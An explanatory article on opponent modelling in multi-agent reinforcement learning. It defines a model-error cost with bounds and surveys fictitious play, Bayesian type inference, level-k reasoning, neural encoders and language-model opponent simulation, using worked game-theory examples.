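# Opponent modelling in multi-agent learning and the costs of wrong opponent models

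## What an opponent model is and how to measure the cost of a wrong one

An opponent model is an agent's prediction of how another agent will act or learn. The agent can be a poker program, a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or any other system whose results depend partly on what others do. The name dates from early work on competitive games such as chess (Albrecht and Stone's 2018 survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*). It is a little misleading, because many researchers also use it when the other agent is a teammate or the driver in the next lane. Co-player is a neutral word for any other agent in the game, whether rival or partner.

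Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes some part of what the agent has observed of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the co-player. The prediction may be about the co-player's next action (a 50% chance of rock, for instance), its type (such as "aggressive" or "defensive") or its goal (such as the patch of food that a rival forager is heading for). A more ambitious model predicts the co-player's learning rule, meaning how its behaviour will change with experience. Many methods don't model this learning. According to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they assume that each episode brings a new opponent drawn from some population, whereas learning-aware agents allow for the updates that one particular co-player will make.

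The oldest reason to model an opponent is to exploit its weaknesses. Chess programs traditionally plan against a flawless opponent, but real players have biases and limited time to think, and a program that knows their limits can do better than one that plays for the worst case. Agents that want to cooperate also need models, because without an agreed protocol or a way to talk they have to predict each other to work together well. A model also makes the agent's own problem simpler. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) points out that an agent that knows for certain how the others will act faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, since their behaviour becomes part of the environment. But the forecast may be wrong, in which case the agent will have solved the wrong problem.

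### Policies, games and best responses

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each". In a one-shot game every player acts once, at the same time, and a table lists the payoffs. A repeated game is a one-shot game played many times by the same players, who remember what happened, so a policy can make an action depend on earlier rounds.

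Stochastic games add a state that changes as the agents act. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines such a game by a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a rule for how everyone's actions lead from one state to the next, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In traffic, for example, the state is where all the cars are, and each driver's move changes it for everybody. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also progresses from one-shot to repeated to stochastic games.

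A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given co-player policy. To compute one, an agent needs an estimate of the co-player's policy, which the opponent model provides. The estimate is hard to get right partly because the co-player may be modelling the agent in turn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the resulting regress, in which agent i has to predict what agent j will do, then what j guesses i will do, and so on with no natural stopping point.

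A Nash equilibrium ends the regress. It is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, the expected payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the first proof that such a value exists, for one-shot games, to John von Neumann in 1928.

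Equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game is safe, but it often misses chances to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, imagine an opponent who has played rock in each of the first thousand rounds. An agent that still plays paper only a third of the time will just break even on average. Outside two-player zero-sum games, the case for equilibrium play is weaker still, because a game can have several equilibria and the other players may be following a different one, or none.

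Exploitability measures how safe a policy is. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is how far the policy's expected payoff falls below the game's equilibrium value against its worst opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each action with probability 1/3 has exploitability 0, while always playing paper has exploitability 1 because an opponent who always plays scissors wins every round.

A policy's results against one opponent can greatly understate how exploitable it is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. The agent lost about 0.72 per game to an opponent that played close to equilibrium. Against its worst opponent it would have lost about 2.4 per game, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than a player who acts at random would lose to its own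 worst opponent. Leduc poker is small enough to calculate these worst-case losses exactly. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, with roughly 10^160 decision points, is too large for that, so Timbers and colleagues train a second agent to exploit the first and use its winnings to estimate the worst-case loss.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Rock-paper-scissors has no room for cooperation. The usual test case for cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves each player with 1 when both could have had 3.

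The iterated prisoner's dilemma repeats this round many times, so the best policy depends on the co-player. Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the co-player's previous move. It became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, although later analysis found that its success depended a good deal on how the tournaments were set up.

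In a game of 100 rounds, the best response to always-defect is to defect throughout, for a total of 100. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when no retaliation can follow, for a total of 99 × 3 + 5 = 302. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

### The model-error cost

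These totals are enough to put a price on a wrong model. Let s be the co-player's real policy and m the agent's model of it. Write u(b, s) for the agent's expected payoff when it follows policy b against s, and B(m) for the best response to m. Then

model-error cost = u(B(s), s) − u(B(m), s)

The cost is the best payoff available against the real co-player, minus the payoff that the agent actually gets by best-responding to its model. It is never negative, and a correct model makes it zero. For the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with an agent that never revises its model, the figures are these:

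| Agent's model | Real co-player | Agent earns | Best available | Model-error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | 302 | 302 | 0 |
| always-defect | tit-for-tat | 104 | 302 | 198 |
| tit-for-tat | always-defect | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| always-defect | always-defect | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The pessimistic mistake loses twice as much payoff as the trusting one and is harder to notice. An agent that mistakes always-defect for tit-for-tat sees an unexpected defection in every round. An agent that mistakes tit-for-tat for always-defect sees only one surprise, a cooperation in the first round. It defects in response to its model, and its defections cause its co-player to defect in the next 99 rounds, which seems to confirm the model.

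To work out how large the cost can get when the model is only slightly wrong, we need a measure of how wrong it is. Total variation distance, written d(m, s), is the largest difference between the probabilities that m and s assign to any one event. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) uses an equivalent form that is easier to calculate, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no action in common. Let R be the payoff range, the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs the agent can receive.

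Suppose first that the agent keeps its own policy b fixed while the co-player's policy changes from m to s. Turning m into s means shifting a share d(m, s) of the probability from some actions to others, and each unit of probability shifted changes the agent's payoff by R at most. So for every b,

|u(b, m) − u(b, s)| ≤ R × d(m, s)

Now rewrite the model-error cost by adding and subtracting the payoffs against the model:

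u(B(s), s) − u(B(m), s) = [u(B(s), s) − u(B(s), m)] + [u(B(s), m) − u(B(m), m)] + [u(B(m), m) − u(B(m), s)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because B(m) is by definition the best policy against m. Each of the outer brackets compares the same policy under m and under s, so neither exceeds R × d(m, s). Therefore

model-error cost ≤ 2 × R × d(m, s)

In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) prove the same result for payoffs between 0 and 1. An agent whose belief is within total variation distance ε of the truth loses at most 2ε by acting on it. The factor is 2 because a wrong belief can make the agent both overrate the action it picks and underrate the one it passes over, each by up to ε.

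No tighter bound holds in general, as matching pennies shows. Each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent's model gives heads a 50% chance, both choices look equally good, so the agent may show heads. If the co-player in fact always shows tails, the agent gets −1 when it could have got +1, a cost of 2. The range R is 2 and the distance is 0.5, so the bound is also 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2. When the distance is more than 0.5, the bound exceeds R and is uninformative, because no mistake in a one-shot game can cost more than R.

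### A rock-heavy opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, the bound and the cost can differ. After watching its opponent for a while, an agent predicts that the opponent will play rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so under this model playing paper should earn 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. That is the best response to the model, so the agent always plays paper.

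Suppose the truth is scissors 50%, rock 25%, paper 25%. Or suppose the opponent, having seen what the agent is doing, simply plays scissors every round. The expected payoffs per round are:

| Agent plays | Under the model | Opponent really scissors-heavy | Opponent always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Paper | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Against the scissors-heavy opponent, the agent gets −0.25 a round where rock would have earned +0.25, so the model-error cost is 0.5 a round. The distance between the model and the truth is half of (0.25 + 0 + 0.25), or 0.25. With R = 2, the bound is 1, twice the actual cost. Against the opponent who always plays scissors, the agent loses 1 a round where it could have won 1, so the model-error cost is 2 a round, the maximum in this game.

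Ganzfried and Sun list several ways in which an agent can end up with such a model. The opponent may have changed its policy since the observations, either because it is learning or because its early play was meant to deceive. A poker player, for example, might begin conservatively, wait for the other players to adjust, and then turn aggressive. The sample may be small and noisy, so chance makes a steady player look biased. The opponent may also follow a fixed policy that doesn't fit the modelling method's assumptions.

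Ganzfried and Sun also prove that an agent does only slightly worse if its model is close to the opponent's real policy, even when it plays a full best response. This is consistent with their warning that a full best response to a single best guess can be highly exploitable, because exploitability covers every possible opponent, including one who studies the agent and moves as far from the model as it likes. How much protection an agent needs therefore depends on whether any opponent has both the motive and the information to do that. The usual protection is a robust response, which gives up some gain against the model to limit such losses.

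### Why errors compound over a long game

If the opponent in the example draws its action from the same probabilities every round, regardless of past play, the loss over a long match is the sum of the losses from each round. A hundred rounds against the scissors-heavy opponent give a loss of 100 × 0.5 = 50. A wrong model does more damage when the co-player's actions change the situation in later rounds, because a single wrong prediction can then spoil every prediction after it.

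An agent in a joint project receives a reward of 1 per round, for up to 100 rounds, as long as its partner stays. The agent's model predicts that the partner will never leave, but the partner actually has a 1% chance of leaving permanently in each round. The model is nearly perfect for any one round, with a distance of 0.01. But the chance that the partner is still there after t rounds is 0.99^t, which falls to about 37% by round 100, so the agent's expected total is about 62.8 instead of the predicted 100. If the agent could instead have committed at the outset to working alone for 0.9 per round, a total of 90, then relying on the wrong model reduces its expected total by about 27.

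The example adapts a construction from Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a standard result in reinforcement learning that bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. Their proof tracks the overlap between the predicted course of events and the real one, meaning the probability on which the two agree. The overlap starts at 1 and each step preserves at least a share 1 − d of it, so at least (1 − d)^t remains after t steps. Outside the overlap, the payoff may be anything from the lowest to the highest.

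A co-player's policy affects both the agent's reward in each round and the state that comes next. Entering the error in both places gives a bound for a game of H rounds. Let R now be the payoff range of one round and d the largest distance between model and real policy in any situation. A fixed policy's predicted total can then be wrong by at most

R × [H − ((1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)^H)]

and the model-error cost is at most twice this, by the same adding and subtracting as before. With a single round the formula reduces to 2 × R × d. While d × H is small, it grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. For an error of 1% and a payoff range of 1, the figures are:

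| Rounds | Bound if the errors only added up | Bound with compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 74.5 |

Older versions of the lemma gave even larger bounds. They counted a new error at every step, so over a long game the misplaced probability added up to more than 1, as Lobel and Parr observe. Lobel and Parr's own bound is exact, because for any given size of error some pair of environments reaches it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this to mean that a cleverer proof will not help, and that improvement has to come from what the model is trained to get right.

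The square also has an informal explanation, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives for a learner that copies an expert. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step and cannot recover after its first mistake, an early mistake loses nearly the whole game, and the expected loss grows like ε × H². The assumption that the learner cannot recover is important. Where players recover quickly from a surprise, the actual loss stays much closer to the simple sum and far below the compounding bound.

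Zhang and colleagues study agents that practise in a simulation, where opponent models replace the real co-players. Their bound on the gap between simulated and real returns is the sum of all the opponent models' errors multiplied by the number of simulated steps plus one, so each additional co-player can add to the error. Their algorithm therefore uses each model for a number of steps inversely proportional to its error. In a ten-step simulation, it uses the most accurate model for all ten steps and a model with twice the error for five, after which the agent asks the real co-player what it would do.

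### Gain missed, losses to an adversary, failed coordination

A model-error cost of 0.5 can combine missed gains and losses to the opponent in different proportions. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium value is a natural point at which to separate them. The missed gain is the amount the agent could have won above that value, and the loss is the amount by which its actual payoff falls below it. Against the scissors-heavy opponent, the agent misses a gain of 0.25 and loses 0.25. Equilibrium play would have avoided the loss but not the missed gain.

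Exploitability puts an upper limit on an agent's losses but doesn't measure the gains it misses. An agent that always plays paper can lose at most 1 a round. An agent that plays the equilibrium loses nothing on average, but against the opponent who has played rock a thousand times, it misses the gain of 1 a round it could have made by playing paper.

Failed coordination is a different kind of loss because no other player gains what the agent loses. An agent that mistakes a tit-for-tat co-player for one that always defects forgoes 198 points over 100 rounds. The co-player also loses 198 points, scoring 99 instead of the 297 it would have scored if the agent had best-responded to its real policy.

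The value of caution therefore depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the cautious policy gives up 0.25 a round against an opponent with the modelled bias, but no opponent can beat it on average. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the cautious policy is to defect, which guarantees at least 1 a round against anyone but loses the agent the 198 points against tit-for-tat. A rival in a zero-sum game also gains from the agent's mistakes and has reason to encourage them, while a partner would usually prefer to correct them. An agent that does not know whether it faces a rival or a partner can't tell which of these losses it is risking.

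### Errors that cost nothing

Many wrong models do no harm. An error has a cost only if it leads the agent to make a worse choice. Suppose the opponent that the agent models as rock-heavy actually plays rock every time. The model is badly wrong, with a distance of 0.5, and the bound allows a cost of up to 2. But paper is still the best response, so the cost is zero, and the agent wins 1 a round instead of the 0.25 it expected.

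In rock-paper-scissors, paper is a best response whenever the opponent plays rock at least a third of the time and scissors at most a third of the time. An agent that plays paper only needs to know whether both conditions hold, and a more precise model wouldn't improve its choice. More generally, let g be the gap between the payoffs of the best and second-best actions under the model. The error can raise the second-best action's payoff by at most R × d and lower the best action's by at most R × d, so the agent's choice stays optimal as long as g is at least 2 × R × d. In the example, g is 0.25 and R is 2, so any error with a distance up to 0.0625 is certain to be harmless, and larger errors may be harmless too.

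A wrong model can also be harmless in a long game. If solitary work had yielded 0.6 a round in the partnership example, for a total of 60, the joint project would have been the right choice under both the agent's model and the partner's actual behaviour. The agent would have overestimated its earnings by 37 points but lost nothing.

Even a useful opponent model stops helping in some settings. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) had two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid where each sees only its surroundings. One version of their learning agent received a map of where its rival was probably heading, produced by a model trained beforehand on games between scripted players. Against a food-seeking rival that the agent had not trained against, this version did better than an agent without the model by 0.31 to 0.52 in food goals. In well-trained settings,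 the advantage vanished against a rival that could see everything and hunted the agent, because that rival's destination was obvious. It also faded on a map dense with food, where both versions did about as well as they could.

Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the predictions after training to test whether the agent was using them. On the dense map, this made little difference. The model had kept training stable, but the trained agent hardly needed its predictions. On the sparse map, the agent did rely on them, though less when it could see more of the grid. A better score with an opponent model is therefore weak evidence that the agent's moves depend on the model's predictions, or that errors in those predictions would lower its score.

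## Choosing a kind of model and fitting it to observed play

Opponent models differ mainly in how much the agent assumes before play begins. An agent that assumes little can fit almost any co-player, but it needs a long record of play. An agent that makes strong assumptions can make useful predictions after three or four rounds, but if those assumptions are false, a longer record may not correct them.

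### No model: the co-player as part of the environment

An agent can do without an opponent model and treat the co-player as part of the environment. It then estimates how much reward each action brings, using only its own observations, actions and rewards. Agents that all learn this way are called independent learners.

The method still rests on an assumption, which is that the environment, co-player included, stays the same. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the agent plays a and the co-player plays b. Write π_t(b | s) for the co-player's policy at time t. An agent that ignores the co-player experiences the average over b:

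P_t(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_t(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The rules of the game, P, never change, but P_t changes whenever π_t does. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that changes in the other agents' policies alone can make an agent's environment non-stationary.

When two independent learners play each other, each one's learning makes the other's data out of date. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns that paper works well against an opponent who favours rock will play more paper. The opponent then learns to play more scissors, so the agent's estimate of paper's payoff is now too high. This shows up as payoff estimates that keep drifting, or as results that get worse with experience.

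In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2022), Yu, Jiang and colleagues trained a goalkeeper in a simulated football game, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and no opponent model. The goalkeeper won 40.6% of games against shooters with fixed policies and 21.5% against shooters that kept learning during the match.

### Counting actions: fictitious play

The simplest explicit model assumes a stationary opponent that draws its action from the same probabilities every round. Fictitious play estimates those probabilities by counting:

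1. Count how often the co-player has taken each action so far.
2. Divide by the number of rounds to get a predicted probability for each action.
3. Play the best response to that prediction.
4. Observe the co-player's action, add it to the counts and repeat.

The agent needs to see the co-player's actions and know its own payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, after seeing three rocks and one scissors, it predicts rock 75% of the time, scissors 25% and paper never, so it expects paper to earn 0.5 a round. The estimate is crude at first, since four rounds are too few to show that the co-player never plays paper.

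According to the history in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way of computing equilibria, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it works in two-player zero-sum games. If both players in such a game follow it, the frequencies of their actions over all rounds played approach a Nash equilibrium. Outside zero-sum games, it converges in some classes of game but not in others.

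Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the distance shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), so a tenfold improvement takes about a thousand times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) then showed that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero.

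### What the stationary assumption costs

These theorems describe long-run averages, and an agent can do very badly while its averages look fine. In matching pennies, with the agent again winning when the coins match, suppose that it predicts whichever side its opponent has shown more often and shows that side itself. If the counts are level, it shows heads. An opponent who knows this rule can work out the agent's next move from the history and show the opposite side:

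| Round | Opponent's past heads and tails | Agent shows | Opponent shows | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | heads | −1 |

The pattern repeats forever, and the agent loses every round. Yet its estimate that the opponent shows heads about half the time is correct, and both players' long-run frequencies match the equilibrium. The model does not include the dependence of the opponent's choice on the history. The run of losses is evidence of this omission, because if the model were right, the agent would lose only about half its rounds, and the chance of ten losses in a row would be about one in a thousand.

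The standard remedy is smooth fictitious play, which adds a random amount to each action's estimated payoff before choosing the highest. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. In the example above, the counts never differ by more than one, so the gap between the estimated payoffs of heads and tails shrinks in proportion to 1/t, much faster than the noise. The noise therefore determines nearly every choice. An opponent who knows the rule but not the random draws can predict those choices little better than chance, so the agent roughly breaks even.

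The general guarantee is a bound on regret, which is how much more the best single fixed policy would have earned than the agent did against the same sequence of opponent policies. With this noise, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T whatever the opponent does, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

But comparing scores against the same sequence of moves ignores how the co-player would have reacted to different play. The agent that defects in all 100 rounds against tit-for-tat scores 104. Given the moves tit-for-tat actually made (one cooperation, then 99 defections), no fixed action would have scored more, so the agent's regret is zero, even though its model-error cost is 198. An agent that only counts cooperations and defections will never discover this loss, because defection is the best response to any fixed frequency of cooperation.

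A model can represent tit-for-tat only if its predictions depend on earlier play. It can keep separate counts for each situation, such as "after I cooperated" and "after I defected". With two actions per player, a round has four possible outcomes, so conditioning on the last round requires four sets of counts and conditioning on the last five requires 4^5 = 1,024. Albrecht and Stone note that too little history makes the predictions unreliable and too much makes the agent learn too slowly. Some methods they survey choose the amount automatically, for example by using the shortest history that predicts about as well as the longest. Others use a more compact form. A machine with two internal states, one for each move, reproduces tit-for-tat exactly, but finding the smallest machine that fits a record of play is computationally hard in general.

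A sensible starting model also helps. One poker program in the survey begins with one in which the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, then shifts the model towards the observed frequencies as hands accumulate. This avoids absurd predictions after only a few hands, but the program still needs data in every situation that matters.

### A list of types, updated by Bayes' rule

Type-based reasoning needs less data because it starts from a list of complete policies, called types, and uses the observed play only to choose among them. An expert can write the types, or the agent can reuse models of earlier co-players. Each type must give a probability for every action after any history. The agent needs a prior, which is its belief in each type before play begins. It then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each type's prior by the probability that the type gave to the observed actions, and rescaling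 the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there are two types of player, the rock-heavy and scissors-heavy types from the earlier example. Each plays its favourite action 50% of the time and the other two 25% each. The agent gives the two types equal priors and then sees three rocks and one scissors.

- Under the rock-heavy type, this sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/32.
- Under the scissors-heavy type, it has probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1/128.

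The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of the rock-heavy type, which is a probability of 80%. Weighting the two types' predictions by 80% and 20% gives a 45% chance of rock, 25% of paper and 30% of scissors. Paper is the best response, with an expected payoff of 0.15 a round. Fictitious play would also choose paper after these four rounds, but its estimate of the payoff would be 0.5 a round, twice what paper earns on average against the rock-heavy type.

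Each further rock doubles the odds, each scissors halves them, and paper leaves them unchanged. A rock-heavy player plays one more rock than scissors in every four rounds on average, so after 40 rounds the odds will typically be around 1,000 to 1. This speed is the method's main attraction when the co-player is one of the types.

The prior can matter as much as the data. If the agent had begun with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the scissors-heavy type, the same four rounds would leave the odds at 9 to 4, and its best response would be rock. In this game more data would soon correct a bad prior. But Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which the prior had a lasting effect on payoffs, which can happen when the agent's beliefs affect what it observes. Suppose a co-player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is either tit-for-tat or a "grim" player, who cooperates until the first defection and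 then defects for ever. As long as the agent cooperates, the two types behave identically and its belief stays at the prior. Defecting once and then cooperating again would tell them apart, but a grim co-player would never cooperate again.

Beliefs that swing back and forth can be a sign that the model fits poorly. Confident beliefs can also be wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1 even when the real co-player is not on the list. Checking the favoured type's predictions against the co-player's later actions is more informative.

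### Co-players that switch or learn

Counting and fixed types both give an observation from a hundred rounds ago the same weight as one from the last round. This is a problem when all the agents are updating their policies, because the history no longer comes from any single set of policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* calls this problem policy drift.

Suppose an opponent plays as the rock-heavy type for 100 rounds and then as the scissors-heavy type. The agent should switch from paper to rock at once, and each round of delay costs it 0.5. If the opponent's actions come up in exactly their average proportions, the delays are as follows:

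| How the agent uses the history | Delay in rounds | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all rounds equally | 50 | 25 |
| Applies Bayes' rule to two fixed types | 96 | 48 |
| Counts only the last 20 rounds | 7 | 3.5 |

The Bayesian agent, which learned fastest at the start, is now the slowest because it assumes the opponent's type never changes. By round 100 its odds for the rock-heavy type have doubled 25 times, and each later round undoes only a quarter of a doubling on average. The agent can recover faster if it assumes the opponent has a small chance of switching type in each round. With a 1% chance, the odds before each new observation cannot exceed 99 to 1, and the agent typically recovers in about 20 rounds or fewer.

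A short memory can also mislead the agent. Against an opponent who stays rock-heavy throughout, an agent that counts only the last 20 rounds will see seven or more scissors over a fifth of the time, which is enough to make it abandon paper even though the opponent hasn't changed. The right memory length depends on how often the opponent changes strategy, which the agent usually has to guess.

An alternative is to keep a long memory but discard it when the opponent seems to have changed. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) applies this to settings where the agent cannot see its opponent's actions. The learner restarts repeatedly in case the opponent has changed, and an added detector helps when the opponent switches only occasionally and is nearly stationary in between. Restarting suits abrupt changes but not a co-player that improves a little after every game, because there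 is no stable stretch long enough to learn from.

When the opponent is learning, the model can include that learning. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, built an early version called LeMOL. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, summarised each episode and used the summary to update a running description of the opponent. They trained it to predict the opponent's actions throughout the opponent's training, so that it could pick up regularities in how the opponent improved.

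LeMOL was tested on Keep-Away, a game in which a defender tries to keep an attacker from a goal without knowing which of two landmarks is the goal. Over 15 runs, LeMOL's predictions were more accurate and more stable than those of a version without the part that tracked the opponent's learning, and the defender also performed better. When the defender had no access to the attacker's policy during training, LeMOL let it roughly match a standard method that did have access. When an untrained opponent model replaced the trained one, play was poor and unstable. The method therefore depends heavily on accurate predictions. It also needs a record of an opponent learning, which is much harder to obtain than a record of an opponent playing. Knowing how a co-player learns could also help an agent steer what that co-player learns.

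### Level-k and deeper reasoning

An agent can predict a co-player it has never seen by working out what the co-player ought to do. The agent needs to know the co-player's payoffs and make a starting assumption, but it needs little or no history. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule and a level-k player best-responds to level k−1. If level 0 always plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again.

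More depth is therefore not always better. Against a real level-0 player, a level-1 agent wins, a level-2 agent loses and a level-3 agent ties. The level-2 agent loses because it overestimates its opponent's reasoning by one step. This kind of error tends to make predictions wrong in the same direction every time.

An agent can hedge by spreading its belief over several levels. Albrecht and Stone describe a model by Camerer and colleagues (2004) in which each player assumes a mixture of lower levels, in the proportions found in the population. The average depth was 1.5 when the model was fitted to a large body of human play. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, so at that average a level-2 player believes that 40% of its possible opponents are level 0 and 60% are level 1. In rock-paper-scissors, it would choose paper, which earns 0.4 on average, over scissors, which earns 0.2. Experiments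 with artificial agents in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in negotiation found no significant benefit beyond level 2. Each additional level requires solving the co-player's decision problem again, and every possible model of the co-player adds another branch to the calculation.

Yu and colleagues combined levels of reasoning with learning. Their agent fits a level-0 model to the opponent's past actions. It then uses a learned simulation of the game to find the opponent's best responses to the agent's own policy. Training a copy of the model on those responses gives level 1, and repeating the process gives higher levels. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to weight the levels by how well each predicted the opponent's recent moves.

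They compared this agent with a version that had only the level-0 model, in the football game and in a zero-sum pursuit task called the Triangle Game. Each figure below is an average over five training runs, and higher scores are better in both games.

| Opponent | Triangle Game score: past play only | Triangle Game score: several levels | Football wins: past play only | Football wins: several levels |
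|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | −1.14 | −1.19 | 59.4% | 59.5% |
| Naive learner | −3.23 | −1.66 | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| Learner that models the agent | −7.10 | −2.75 | 55.7% | 64.2% |

A model of past play was enough against fixed opponents, but it lagged behind opponents that were learning, and the loss was greatest when the opponent was also modelling the agent. Average prediction error improved much less than payoff. Against the modelling opponents in the Triangle Game, the error fell by only about 5%, from 8.19 to 7.81, while the score rose by more than 4 points. A small average improvement in prediction can raise the payoff a lot if it comes when the agent's choice depends on the prediction.

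### Neural encoders

All the models so far require someone to decide in advance what form the co-player's policy takes. A neural encoder instead learns how to describe the co-player. It turns the agent's observations into a short list of numbers, which the agent's policy receives as an extra input. Training adjusts the encoder so that another network can predict something about the co-player from those numbers. Training takes many episodes against varied co-players and usually uses information that the agent won't have afterward, such as what the co-player saw.

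Designers still have to choose what the encoder should predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests whether any single choice works everywhere. Its system, MIX, trains a separate encoder to predict each of four things: the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how to weight the four encoders for each task. The test games were Kuhn poker (a very small poker game), a chase in which the agent sees only part of the field, a food-gathering game that sometimes requires cooperation, and football against six opponents. Results were averages over 5 to 20 training runs, depending on the game.

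Each of the four encoders did poorly on its own in at least one game. One earlier method, which predicts actions and observations, did well in Kuhn poker, where a hand lasts only two or three steps, but did poorly in games with more complex rewards. Another, which predicts future states, was competitive in food-gathering but did worse than an agent with no opponent model in one version of the chase, probably because future states are hard to predict from a partial view. MIX matched or beat the earlier methods in most settings, and its advantage was largest when the opponents differed most from one another. All methods did worse against unfamiliar opponents. The opponents never changed their policies, so the experiments don't show whether the learned description would stay accurate as an opponent learned.

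A separate check confirmed that the encoder captured information about the opponent. A simple classifier, trained on 1,600 episodes and tested on 400 others, identified the opponent from the numbers MIX's encoder produced at a rate well above chance. In Kuhn poker, the numbers from an untrained encoder were almost useless for this.

Petran and Edelkamp's foraging experiments show in more detail when such predictions help. Their agents trained for 30,000 episodes against one scripted food-seeker, with three training runs per setting. They played on either a dense map with five pieces of food or a sparse one with seven, and could see either two or five squares away. The model was trained on recorded games, with each earlier moment labelled in hindsight with the place where the opponent eventually found food. It had to be trained in advance because the agent otherwise learned to ignore its early,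 nearly random predictions.

The model made training much more stable. When the learning algorithm looked only one step ahead for rewards, agents without the model had failed runs in three of the four combinations of map and visibility, while agents with it had none. The failures were probably due to the difficulty of learning from rare, delayed rewards, since the opponent in these runs was a fixed script and not a co-player that kept changing.

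A well-trained agent relied on the predictions most when it had the narrower view on the sparse map, where it collected 3.33 pieces of food per game against its training opponent. With the predictions blanked out, it collected 2.23, about half a piece fewer than an agent that had never had a model. With the wider view, blanking them out reduced its score by 0.48 pieces instead of 1.10. Some of this loss may have occurred because the agent had never received blank predictions in training.

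Much of the advantage also depended on what else the agents knew. When both kinds of agent began with a map of likely positions, the model's advantage dropped from 0.96 to 0.04 with the wider view and from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrower view. Each setting had only three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the gain of 0.31 against the unfamiliar food-seeker had a standard deviation of 0.31.

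### Language models that simulate an opponent

Large language models contain much knowledge about how people and programs behave, so they can serve as opponent models without further training. But they don't reliably use this knowledge unless prompted to. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate the price of an item 20 times, giving each copy the full record of earlier negotiations. In most pairings, the average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

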